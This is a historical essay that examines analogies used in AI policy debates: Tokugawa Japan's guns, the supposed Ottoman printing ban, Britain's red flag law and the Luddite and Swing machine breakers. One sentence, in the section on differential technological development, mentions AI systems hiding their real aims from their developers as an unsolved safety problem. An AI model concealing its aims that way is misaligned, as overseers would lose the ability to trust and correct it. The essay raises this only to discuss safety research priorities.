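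Constructivism prevailed in universities but had little effect on public debate. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), observes that American politicians and AI researchers talk about AI as something that happens to society. He quotes Winner's complaint that constructivist ideas help reconstruct past choices but are "distinctly impotent" on present ones. Military historians similarly disagree about whether guns themselves transformed governments in Europe and Japan. Morillo, in *Guns and Government* (2017), suggests that determinists tend to persuade the public partly because their explanation is simple, while their critics have not agreed on an alternative.

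Dafoe thinks that each side is right at its own scale. Someone who studies waves by watching the wind and throwing stones into the water will see no sign of the Moon, even though it causes the tides. Similarly, a close study of one invention shows people making choices, as constructivists argue, while a study of many centuries shows patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe attributes those patterns to military-economic competition.

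Any group can use or ignore a new technology. But if using it makes one group stronger or richer, that group can take land, trade or capital from the others, or threaten to. The others must then adopt the technology too or lose resources. After enough rounds of this, the surviving societies are mostly those that use the technology, whatever their members would have preferred. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

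Leaders can foresee a defeat and adopt the technology in time, so few societies need to suffer one. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term from the history of aviation, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than by crashing aeroplanes. This idea makes the theory more realistic but harder to test because, as Dafoe acknowledges, a government that adopts a weapon for fear of its rivals may look just like one that adopts it out of ambition.

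Leaders can also be wrong about whether a rival is pursuing a technology. The Technology and Society essay recounts how Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb helped start the American bomb project. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Competition did push the United States to develop the bomb, but much of the pressure came from a mistaken belief that better information might have corrected.

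### When the pressure is strong or weak

The theory allows the pressure on societies to vary from place to place and over time, and distance is one condition that affects it. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. But the sea can't be the whole explanation, because Japan sent large armies across it to invade Korea in the 1590s, with firearms units making up about 30 percent of the force. The peace that followed also depended on politics, since the states of East Asia fought each other much less often than European states did and did not compete to build overseas empires.

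The frequency of war matters because armies at war have a reason to improve their weapons. Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) applies this argument to China. During a century of wars that ended with Napoleon's defeat, Europeans improved their gun designs, iron quality and powder manufacture. China was mostly at peace and made no such improvements before Britain attacked it in the first Opium War of 1839–42. China then built shipyards, arms factories and an armoured steam fleet, but still lost a war to Japan in 1894–95. Andrade blames that defeat on China's political institutions rather than its weapons. A state under pressure from rivals can therefore acquire a technology without becoming able to use it well.

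The size of the advantage is a third condition, because forcing a distant country to change its ways is expensive. Japanese officials had known since 1643 about the flintlock, a gun fired by striking a flint and handier than the matchlock, which needs a burning cord. A Dutch captain gave the shogun one in 1721. Flintlocks never spread in Japan, but this did the country no harm for a very long time because no army carrying them attacked it. The gap between a matchlock and a steam warship was much larger.

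Economic pressure can have the same effect more slowly. In Dafoe's example, Britain kept small local power stations, which arguably suited its tradition of local democracy, until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, well after Britain had begun its national grid, but this error barely weakens the argument.

### What happened to the guns

Dafoe's account of Japan resembles the best-known English book on the subject, *Giving Up the Gun* (Perrin, 1995), first published in 1979. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Many later writers have repeated this claim, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) traces it through academic works, a BBC report and the arguments of both sides in the American gun control debate. Enomoto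 suggests that the book appealed to readers who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's thesis since the 1980s because the archives contradict it.

Village records list large numbers of guns. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase during the years when Japan had supposedly given them up. The 955 households of Shiiba, a mountain district, had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Farmers often owned more guns than the samurai who ruled them. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, farmers had more than 1,000 guns, compared with 200 for the samurai.

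One estimate puts the total number of guns over the whole Tokugawa period at 150,000 to 200,000, in a country that had about 30 million people by the early 1700s. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, notes that this estimate is based on the size of the samurai population, so the true number could be far higher. Howell found that people regarded village guns mainly as farm tools for scaring or killing the boar and deer that ate the crops.

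The authorities did restrict guns severely. From 1607 the shogunate allowed only the gunsmiths of Nagahama to make them, and only with its permission. It later required licences, and in the 1680s a shogun extended controls from the region around Edo, now Tokyo, to the rest of the country. In Matsumoto, apparently during the count of 1687, inspectors examined 1,040 guns and confiscated 500. In the larger domain of Kishu they confiscated 8,013 and left 6,994 in use. Villages helped enforce the rules, and one refused to renew a man's permission to keep a gun because his neighbours thought him selfish.

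These measures were meant to protect the regime and the class system, and the rulers did not want to get rid of guns. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how firearms became farm tools for commoners and ceremonial objects for the warrior class. Lords paraded musketeers on their journeys to Edo. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a salvo of gunfire, and the first Tokugawa shogun, Ieyasu, had a legendary reputation as a marksman. This is hard to reconcile with the idea, common among writers who follow Perrin, that samurai thought guns dishonourable.

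Gunmaking skills also survived. Dafoe is right that the shogunate gathered gunsmiths in one town and paid them a stipend. But it paid them whether or not they made guns, so that they wouldn't need to sell any illegally, and they went on working. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a history for visitors from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), also notes that gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate. At Sakai, another centre of the trade, production peaked in the mid-seventeenth century, with 3,883 guns in 1653, and had fallen to about 500 a year or fewer by 1700. Shooting schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621, and more than 200 by the end of the Tokugawa period.

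Japan did fall behind in firearms innovation. Gunsmiths could sell only what officials approved, farmers had no use for a better military weapon, and samurai spent their money on decoration. Japan had plenty of guns when Perry arrived, but most were of a design that Europeans had abandoned around 1700.

The corrected history supports Dafoe's mechanism better than it supports his illustration of it. Weapons stagnated while no rival threatened the country, as the theory predicts. But Dafoe wanted a case in which a community chose a direction "contrary to what was demanded" by competition, and Tokugawa Japan faced little competition. The lords had fought one another for more than a century but could no longer do so. The shogun made them live in Edo in alternate years and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages, and guards on the main roads searched for guns being carried into the city.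 Japan shows that a government can keep a military technology from advancing when it has subdued its rivals at home and has none nearby, but not how long a society could refuse a technology that its neighbours were already using against it.

### What Perry changed

Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and returned the next year with more. In March 1854 the shogunate agreed to open two ports to American ships. The threat of force was real and the shogunate could not resist it, but some of Dafoe's details are doubtful. The steamers had wooden hulls, not metal ones, and historians dispute whether Perry gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop.

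Foreign pressure on Japan predated Perry, however. Smith's *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan* describes the familiar story of Perry opening an isolated country as a mythology. Japan had traded throughout with the Dutch, the Chinese, Korea and the Ryukyu Kingdom, and it received foreign news through this trade. In 1842, after learning of China's defeat in the Opium War, the shogunate withdrew its order to fire on foreign ships. That year the scholar Sakuma Shozan also wrote a critique of Edo's coastal defences. This looks like Dafoe's vicarious selection, though it did not lead to enough rearmament to matter by 1853.

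The shogunate found it hard to respond because it had built its power on keeping the domains weak. It lacked the money to rearm the country by itself, and any domain it allowed to rearm might turn on it. Western warships shelled Choshu and Satsuma in 1863 and 1864, and both domains then bought modern weapons. Romanchev (2024) finds that the flood of weapons imported after 1853 was used in the civil war that produced the Meiji Restoration, not against foreigners. Perry's visit set off the change, but much of the competition that completed it was among the Japanese.

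### From Japan to AI

To apply the case to AI, we need to know what could protect a country without advanced AI as being an island protected Japan. It could be anything that makes it difficult or risky for countries with advanced AI to impose their will. Nuclear weapons might do this against a military threat. Wiblin made a similar point about Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and doesn't plan its cities for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but said the fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics. Protection against economic competition would be harder to find. A country that banned AI would still have to trade with countries that used it, unless it restricted trade as tightly as the Tokugawa did.

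Perry's counterpart would be a state, or perhaps a company, whose AI gave it enough power to dictate terms. Steam warships already existed when Japan had to decide how to respond to them, and the Japanese could not have prevented Americans from building them. A small country that rejects AI today is in much the same position. The leading AI developers are in a different position because the rivals they fear are mostly one another. If all of them stopped, nobody could play Perry's role until another developer caught up. The Tokugawa case is therefore a warning to a country that abstains alone, but it is much less relevant to a pause that includes all the leading developers.

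The delay would probably be shorter than Japan's. Matchlocks remained usable weapons for two centuries because guns improved slowly and few foreign powers had the means or the desire to attack. AI is improving quickly, and Dafoe notes that developers can forecast years ahead how large and capable their models will be by using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. A country that refused AI and fell further behind each year could eventually face an overwhelming gap. The Japanese case gives no basis for estimating whether that would take years or decades.

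Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that bans "only delay the inevitable". Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, so this conclusion suits its business. The essay's evidence includes inventions that several people made independently, such as the telephone. These suggest that an invention becomes likely once its components exist. They are weaker evidence that a society will use it, since the flintlock remained a curiosity in Japan for two centuries. A delay of that length also matters, because about eight generations lived during it.

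A more promising reply to Dafoe is to accept the mechanism but rely on an agreement among rivals to relieve the pressure. This requires that each rival can check on the others. Tokugawa Japan had a small example of such an agreement. Enomoto reports an informal understanding that lords would not use firearms against protesting villagers and villagers would not use them against their lords. Both sides kept their guns, and protesters who brought them fired only to signal one another. The understanding held with few exceptions, partly because a lord who broke it would have lost his legitimacy.

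It also held because a stronger power enforced it. The shogunate generally prohibited lords from shooting at protesters, and an ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out whole villages that used weapons in disputes over land or water. No government has such authority over the United States and China. But states have limited some weapons without a common ruler, and some researchers have proposed an agreement on AI between the two countries. Dafoe himself calls coordination "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for a good outcome. He argues that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of even imperfectly controlled AI to what was safe.

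### Changing the order of inventions

Dafoe also believes that people can influence the direction and timing of technology, even without an agreement. They can speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers they protect against, an approach usually called differential technological development. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have invented before the car, sparing drivers a wait of decades. Drago makes the same case against Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive even if they cannot prevent them.

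Dafoe warns that this is difficult. Someone has to identify two technical paths that would both work, which is knowledge investors pay for, and then predict the distant consequences of each. The effort may also be redundant. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Companies needed something like it to make their products useful, so without those researchers it might have arrived about two years later. Dafoe still considers safety research worthwhile, but advises concentrating on problems that the market will not solve in time. One such problem may be AI systems hiding their real aims from their developers, because today's products can sell well without a solution to it.

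## Are the stories of the Ottoman printing ban and the British red flag law true?

Many people still believe that Japan gave up its guns, decades after historians rejected the idea. Two similar stories circulate in the AI debate. In one, the Ottoman sultans banned the printing press and the Middle East fell behind Europe. In the other, Britain required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every car and so crippled its car industry. Omar Al Olama, who became the world's first AI minister in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2017, has told the Ottoman story for years and has also cited Britain's early motor laws.

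### Al Olama's case against overregulation

At a business-school event in Dubai in 2019, Al Olama said that the Middle East had been the most advanced region in the world from 813 until 1455, when it turned down Gutenberg's press. "Today we are still paying the price," he said, according to IMD's *Whoever leads the AI race will lead the future, UAE minister says* (2019).

*World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023), published in Fortune, reports a fuller version that Al Olama gave in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In his telling, calligraphers asked the sultan to protect their jobs, and religious scholars warned that people would print false Qur'ans. The sultan's advisers did not know what the press would do, so they proposed to ban it and watch what happened to other societies. Al Olama compared these worries to present fears that AI will cause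 job losses and misinformation. "We overregulated a technology," he said, adding that the Middle East banned the press for 200 years. *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry* (Abbas, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he told another audience that Britain had overregulated its motor industry in the 1800s. He presumably meant the Locomotive Acts, one of which required the red flag.

Al Olama supports some regulation. In his TIME essay *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), he argued that governments must not wait for an AI catastrophe before they regulate. He gave two examples of rules that followed disasters. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to revised international safety guidelines, and a collision between two airliners at Tenerife in 1977 led to standard phrases in air traffic control.

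In July 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, spoke in Geneva at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reports that he warned AI could become "tyrannical" by reinforcing existing concentrations of economic and technological power, and called for stronger international institutions and independent judicial mechanisms to oversee it across borders. The UAE state news agency's account, published in Aletihad as *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), instead emphasised his call for other countries to shift their focus "from regulation to governance of impact and outcomes".

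In October he told the broadcaster CNBC that the UAE would not slow AI development or ask companies to stop, as Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) reports. He also said that AI companies mislead people by calling themselves "labs", which makes profit-seeking businesses sound like charities, and that governments should hold them accountable. He therefore wants rules that make companies answer for harm without slowing development. The printing and motoring stories support only his case against slowing development, by suggesting that slowing a technology can set a country back for a very long time.

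### What the sultans ordered

In the usual version of the Ottoman story, Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) looks for evidence of such bans. Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz, summarises the findings in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. Writers mention four bans, but Schwartz could find only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered that nobody prevent European booksellers from selling Arabic books in the empire. In 1727 Ahmed III authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Hungary, to print books in Istanbul.

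Schwartz traced the story of the Ottoman printing ban to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, who had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic. Thevet wrote that Bayezid and Selim had forbidden printed books on pain of death, but he offered no evidence. A century later Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that there was any ban but noted that people commonly believed in one. In the late eighteenth century an official at the French royal library dated the ban to 1515, citing manuscript notes that scholars cannot identify.

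The story lasted partly because it was useful. Europeans took it as a sign of Eastern inferiority. Nineteenth-century Ottoman and Arab historians used the history of printing to argue that a modern society had to limit the influence of religion. In the twentieth century the historian Bernard Lewis gave the story new authority. Like the nineteenth-century historians, Al Olama tells the story to persuade his own region to modernise.

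Printing may have been restricted even though the decrees are missing. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, note that a Turkish scholar challenged the 1485 decree as early as 1916 because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. This discredits anyone who claims to have seen the decree there, but it also means that we should not expect to find a copy even if the decree was real. They think that some severe restriction existed. According to the decree of 1727, printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden", which suggests that something had kept it hidden. Historians also disagree about the decree of 1588. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, writes that it banned imports of the Qur'an.

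The claim that the Middle East banned the press for 200 years is still false. Jewish refugees from Spain completed the first book printed in Istanbul, a code of Jewish law, in December 1493. Titleman estimates that the city eventually produced about 800 works in Hebrew characters. An Armenian press opened there in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. In 1706, 21 years before the sultan's decree, a Christian deacon in the Ottoman city of Aleppo printed a book of psalms in Arabic script. But Muslims in the empire did print almost nothing in their own languages for nearly three centuries after Gutenberg.

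### Why printing came late

Ottoman printing after 1727 offers a partial test of whether a ban had been the main obstacle. Müteferrika had the sultan's permission, working presses and support at court. By Ayalon's count, he produced sixteen books in about 10,000 copies before he died in 1746, and Istanbul's printers added only eight more titles by 1800. European printers had issued some 30,000 titles, in 15 to 20 million copies, by 1500. If a ban had been holding back a large demand for books, lifting it should have produced more than 24 titles in 73 years. The test is only partial because the sultan still barred Müteferrika from printing religious works, which readers wanted most.

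Demand for printed books was probably weak. Coşgel and colleagues cite estimates that only 2 to 3 percent of the Ottoman population could read in about 1800, compared with 10 to 30 percent in sixteenth-century Western Europe. They note, however, that early printing may have raised European literacy. Wages were also lower in Istanbul than in north-western Europe. Antoine Galland, a French scholar who knew the empire well, reported little market for printed books.

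Printers also had to compete with scribes. Fine manuscripts had more prestige than printed books, and scribes also made cheaper copies that could compete with print on price. Many investors in Istanbul's Jewish presses never recovered their money, partly because good paper, imported from Italy and France, was expensive.

Arabic script made printing more expensive. Its letters join and change shape according to their place in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for Latin script and must fit them together precisely. European presses still managed to print Arabic from the early sixteenth century, but some of them served missionaries or scholars and did not depend on sales to Ottoman readers.

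Older histories often blamed the copyists, as Al Olama does. Those histories relied on Marsigli's report that Istanbul had 80,000 of them. Ayalon calls the figure fantastic, because it would mean about one in three of the city's men made books for a living. Historians also have little evidence that copyists formed an organised guild. Some scribes resented Müteferrika's press and held a mock funeral for their pens and inkwells after it appeared, but nothing suggests they could make a sultan forbid it.

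Schwartz considered it ahistorical even to ask why the Ottomans took so long to adopt printing, because the question treats Europe's experience as normal. Ayalon replies that comparing the Ottomans with Europe is legitimate if historians stay alert to their own assumptions. The comparison helps to test explanations for the delay. Europe also had poverty, illiteracy, suspicious clergy and anxious scribes, yet printing spread there within decades. Anyone who blames one of these for the Ottoman delay must explain why it mattered more in Istanbul.

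### Why a ruler might want guns but not books

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin attempt such an explanation. They begin by noting that the Ottomans adopted guns quickly, which is hard to explain if Muslims were generally suspicious of new things. Their model describes a ruler who wants as much tax revenue as possible. People pay more readily when they consider the ruler legitimate. The ruler relies on soldiers to force them to pay, and on religious authorities and local notables to secure their loyalty. A new technology raises revenue by making society richer, but it can also weaken the people who keep taxpayers obedient.

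Let θ stand for how much use of the technology the ruler allows, from 1 (none) to θ* (the most productive use). Output grows in proportion to θ. The share of output that the ruler can collect varies with e^(γθ), where γ is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. Revenue is then

R(θ) = kθe^(γθ)

with k a positive constant. The slope of this curve is ke^(γθ)(1 + γθ). If γ is negative, revenue rises until θ reaches −1/γ and falls after that, so the ruler's best policy depends on γ:

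- If γ is greater than −1/θ*, revenue rises all the way to θ*, and the ruler allows every use.
- If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, the ruler allows uses only up to θ = −1/γ.
- If γ is less than −1, the ruler does best by suppressing the technology altogether.

As an exaggerated example, suppose that unrestricted printing would quadruple output (θ* = 4) and that γ is −0.5. Leaving out k, the ruler collects 0.61 with no printing, 0.74 if printing is limited to θ = 2, and 0.54 if it is unrestricted. The ruler would therefore be poorer with unrestricted printing than with none, even though society would be four times richer.

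Guns strengthened the sultan's soldiers, so γ was positive for guns. Printing threatened the religious scholars, who taught students face to face and controlled who could pass on a text. The economists argue that European rulers had come to depend less on the Church more than a century before Gutenberg, and so had less to lose from printing. By the eighteenth century, local notables had also become an important source of loyalty in the Ottoman Empire, so the sultan could risk permitting a press. The model also includes the cost of enforcing a ban. Officials could police a ban on Arabic type more cheaply than a ban on particular titles, which would explain why Jews and Armenians were free to print in their own scripts.

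The model explains both the guns and the books with a single idea, and it fits the partial permission of 1727. But nobody has measured γ, and the evidence for the restriction it explains is indirect. The model also does little to explain why so few books were printed after the decree. Coşgel and colleagues accept that Ottoman demand was lower than Europe's but argue that society would still have gained from printing. Some of those gains, such as higher literacy and faster growth, would have gone to the public rather than to the printer who paid for the press. Private publishers in Meiji Japan faced the same problem with translations until the state paid for them.

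If the model is right, the sultans restricted printing to protect their own power, so the lesson differs from Al Olama's. Applied to AI, the model predicts that an insecure government will quickly adopt systems that help it watch or coerce people, and will restrict those that let people inform themselves.

### The man with the red flag

Parliament did pass the Locomotive Acts, but it wrote the first three for steam traction engines. The engines weighed many tons, pulled wagons and threshing machines, damaged roads and frightened horses.

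| Year | Main rules | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | Speed limit of 10 mph on open roads and 5 mph in towns; weight limit of 12 tons | Traction engines and other steam vehicles |
| 1865 | Limits of 4 mph and 2 mph; a crew of three, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag | The same |
| 1878 | No flag, but someone still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead; same speed limits | The same |
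| 1896 | No walker for vehicles under 3 tons; limit of 14 mph, which officials reduced to 12 | Light vehicles, including petrol cars |

People who cite the Acts often get the order of events wrong. Parliament passed the "Red Flag Act" in 1865, and Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886, yet Kyprianou, in an Open University law blog about self-driving cars, writes that the Act sought to hinder the rise of the automobile. The law applied to cars because it covered any vehicle powered by steam or by anything other than an animal. In 1881 a court ruled that even a steam tricycle counted as a locomotive.

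Human Progress, a website that promotes free markets and innovation, says that the 1865 Act "certainly stunted any early car industry". Some evidence supports this. A few engineers were building light steam carriages in Britain around 1860, and a carriage that could legally go no faster than a pedestrian would have attracted few customers. Edward Butler, who built a petrol tricycle in London in the late 1880s, wrote in 1890 that he had given it up because the authorities would not accept it on the roads.

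The old rules probably did limited damage to the British petrol car industry. French and German firms began to sell petrol cars regularly around 1890, so the rules held British makers back for perhaps six years. Parliament changed the law soon after the first imported cars arrived. In 1913 British firms still made fewer vehicles than French ones, about 34,000 compared with about 45,000, although by then they were ahead of German firms.

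Other causes fit the later years better. The economic historian S. B. Saul argued in 1962 that British engineers before 1914 cared too much about the car's design and too little about its production. During a boom in the mid-1890s, investors put their money into bicycle companies, and the promoter Harry Lawson bought up patents to try to monopolise the new car trade. Makers of traction engines, which the Acts were written to control, prospered and exported them around the world.

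The Acts are better evidence for a narrower warning about how laws define what they regulate. Parliament's definition was so broad that rules for heavy steam engines also covered light cars that nobody had yet invented. A law that defines dangerous AI by the computation used in training could similarly cover harmless later systems, or it could miss dangerous ones that need less computation. Regular review would help, and Al Olama's essay calls for regulation that can adapt quickly.

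### What is left of the lesson

Al Olama's argument depends on a link between regulation and decline. The Ottomans did adopt printing late, but the ban that supposedly caused the delay is undocumented. Britain's red flag law was real but had a much smaller effect than the story suggests. Since neither case establishes the link, neither shows what regulation would do to a country's AI industry. Other explanations for the Ottoman delay would also imply different policies. If the Ottomans printed little because few people could read or afford books, a government that wants the benefits of AI should address education and incomes before worrying about regulation. If Arabic type was the obstacle, the government should fund the adaptation of AI to local languages.

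Treating Al Olama's story as a parable is a fair defence of its general lesson, because excessive regulation can do harm whether or not Selim I banned the press. Similarly, a doctor who warns against smoking with an invented patient is still right about smoking, but only because of other evidence. Al Olama would also need evidence beyond the story.

One possible replacement is the case of Paris, where Coşgel and colleagues report that the scribes' guild delayed printing to protect its members' work. That claim also needs checking, and the delay lasted only 20 years. Paris later became one of Europe's great centres of printing. The case would support a warning that rules to protect jobs can slow a technology down, but not that they can ruin a civilisation.

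The defence also doesn't address the size of the harm. A parable can remind an audience that overregulation does harm, but a government deciding whether to delay an AI system by six months needs to know roughly how much. Al Olama's claims that the ban lasted 200 years and that the region still suffers from it suggest that the harm is enormous, but historians have been unable to confirm either claim.

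## What did the Luddites and the Swing rioters want, and what did they get?

Historians have found little evidence that calligraphers persuaded a sultan to protect their jobs, as they do in Al Olama's story, but English workers certainly tried to stop employers from using machines against them. The Luddites broke more than a thousand textile machines from 1811 onwards. In 1830 farm labourers attacked hundreds of threshing machines in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing".

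"Luddite" later became an insult for anyone who opposes technology. David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, called the fear that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day", according to NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026). Some critics of AI have adopted the name with pride. *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) mentions a group of young New Yorkers who call themselves the Luddite Club, and notes that the Wall Street Journal declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer". Both uses depend on claims about what the machine breakers wanted and what happened to them.

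### Demands in three regions

The Luddites signed their letters with the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly smashed his master's knitting frame. Kevin Binfield, who edited an anthology of their writings, told NPR that there is no evidence Ludd existed or that the movement had a leader. The movement began during a slump, after the war with Napoleon had closed export markets and poor harvests had made bread expensive.

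The first attacks took place around Nottingham in March 1811. The stocking frame had existed since 1589, and the men who broke frames earned their living by working them, although NPR describes the attacks as a response to new automated machinery. The men objected to how the hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, used the frames. Some hosiers had wide sheets of fabric knitted, cut up and sewn into cheap stockings that soon came apart. They also hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship and cut the rates paid for each piece. Luddites demanded "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price" in a song quoted in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*.

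In Yorkshire the Luddites were mostly croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Two machines, the gig mill and the shearing frame, could do this work with far less labour, and the croppers wanted them gone. In Lancashire and Cheshire, handloom cotton weavers attacked factories that used power looms. Crowds there also rioted over the price of food.

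### From petitions to executions

Workers in all these trades had appealed to Parliament. The croppers asked it to enforce a Tudor law against gig mills, but Parliament suspended the old laws on the woollen trade in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers petitioned for a minimum wage, which the House of Commons rejected in 1808. In 1812 the Nottingham knitters promoted a bill against fraudulent work and low pay. The Commons passed a weakened version, but the House of Lords rejected it. The workers also could not legally organise a strike, because Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799.

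The government responded to the attacks by deploying up to 14,000 soldiers, more than Wellington first took to fight the French in Portugal in 1808, according to Wooldridge's *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (2026). In March 1812 the Frame Breaking Act made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking frame. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, arguing that poverty had driven the knitters to violence.

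The violence worsened that spring. In April about 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, and its defenders fatally wounded two of them. Later that month Luddites shot dead William Horsfall, a mill owner who had boasted that he would ride up to his saddle in their blood. In January 1813 judges at York had 17 men hanged for Horsfall's murder, the attack on the mill, and robberies. Courts in Lancashire and Cheshire had already hanged ten people, some of them for food riots. Another wave of frame breaking in the Midlands ended in 1816 with a raid on a lace factory in Loughborough, for which seven more men were hanged.

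### Bargaining by riot

In a 1952 essay, the historian Eric Hobsbawm called much of this violence "collective bargaining by riot". On this reading, the machine was a convenient target in a dispute about pay. Strikes were illegal and hard to organise among people who worked at home, but a few men with hammers could impose costs on an employer in one night. The threat of such attacks also discouraged other workers from accepting low rates.

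The Nottingham evidence fits this well. Frame breakers often spared the frames of hosiers who paid the old rates, even when they smashed others beside them. Many hosiers raised their rates during the winter of 1811–12, and the attacks then subsided, but the increases didn't last. According to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, the historian George Rudé extended Hobsbawm's reading to other crowds of the period and emphasised their attachment to traditional values.

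Hobsbawm's phrase fits Yorkshire less well, because the croppers there stood to lose their whole trade. An 1812 letter to a Huddersfield manufacturer demanded a law against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". That wording allowed for harmless machinery, but the croppers objected to specific labour-saving machines as such. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a book on the Luddites, says they hated "the way the machinery was being used" and not the machinery itself. This is right about the knitters but needs qualifying for the croppers. The knitters also wanted to keep out people who had not served an apprenticeship, which protected the trade's pay partly at the expense of poorer workers who wanted to enter it.

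### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers spent the winter threshing, which meant beating the crop with a flail to separate the grain from its husks. This work supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, attacks on officials and demands for higher wages.

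A bad harvest, revolutions in France and Belgium, and the enclosure of much of the common land on which labourers once kept animals also contributed to the unrest. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the phrase "threshing machine". They found 549 relevant advertisements, mostly for farms on sale with a machine or from makers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture and compared the combined data with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one or more.

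This comparison alone can't show that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, and something else may have led to both machines and riots in some parishes. The economists therefore needed something that influenced whether farmers bought machines but did not otherwise affect rioting, and they chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay made wheat harder to grow in most of Britain.

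After allowing for region, population density and other characteristics, they found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.033 fewer recorded machines than one with no heavy soil, and 0.214 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of one machine:

0.214 / 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots

A simple correlation gives only about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine. Caprettini and Voth attribute the difference partly to gaps in their data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of them had appeared in the advertisements. These gaps weaken the simple correlation, but they also inflate the larger estimate, because each recorded machine represents several real ones. If the sources recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, one real machine would have caused roughly 0.7 riots, still more than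 double the average of 0.31 per parish.

The causal claim depends on whether wheat-growing parishes had other reasons to riot. They had no more unrest than other parishes before 1830, and they did not differ noticeably in poor relief or in the share of people working in agriculture. A bad harvest that hurt wheat more than other crops could still have contributed. The study also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The link was stronger where more land had been enclosed. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they rest on simple correlations.

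### Did the riots delay the machines?

The Luddites did not noticeably slow the spread of the machines they feared. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. In Yorkshire the number of gig mills reportedly rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817. By then 1,170 of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work. After the raid on his lace factory in Loughborough, John Heathcoat moved his business to Devon, and the town lost the factory's jobs.

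The Swing rioters had more success. Many farmers dismantled their threshing machines during the riots or left them idle afterwards, and some raised wages. Hobsbawm and Rudé, in their 1969 history *Captain Swing*, judged the labourers the most effective machine breakers of the century. Caprettini and Voth's 2017 working paper, an early version of the threshing study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas affected. The version published in 2020 does not include this result, so the finding is weak evidence that riots can hold back a technology for that long. Farmers with plenty of cheap labour also had less reason to buy machines, whether or not they feared a riot.

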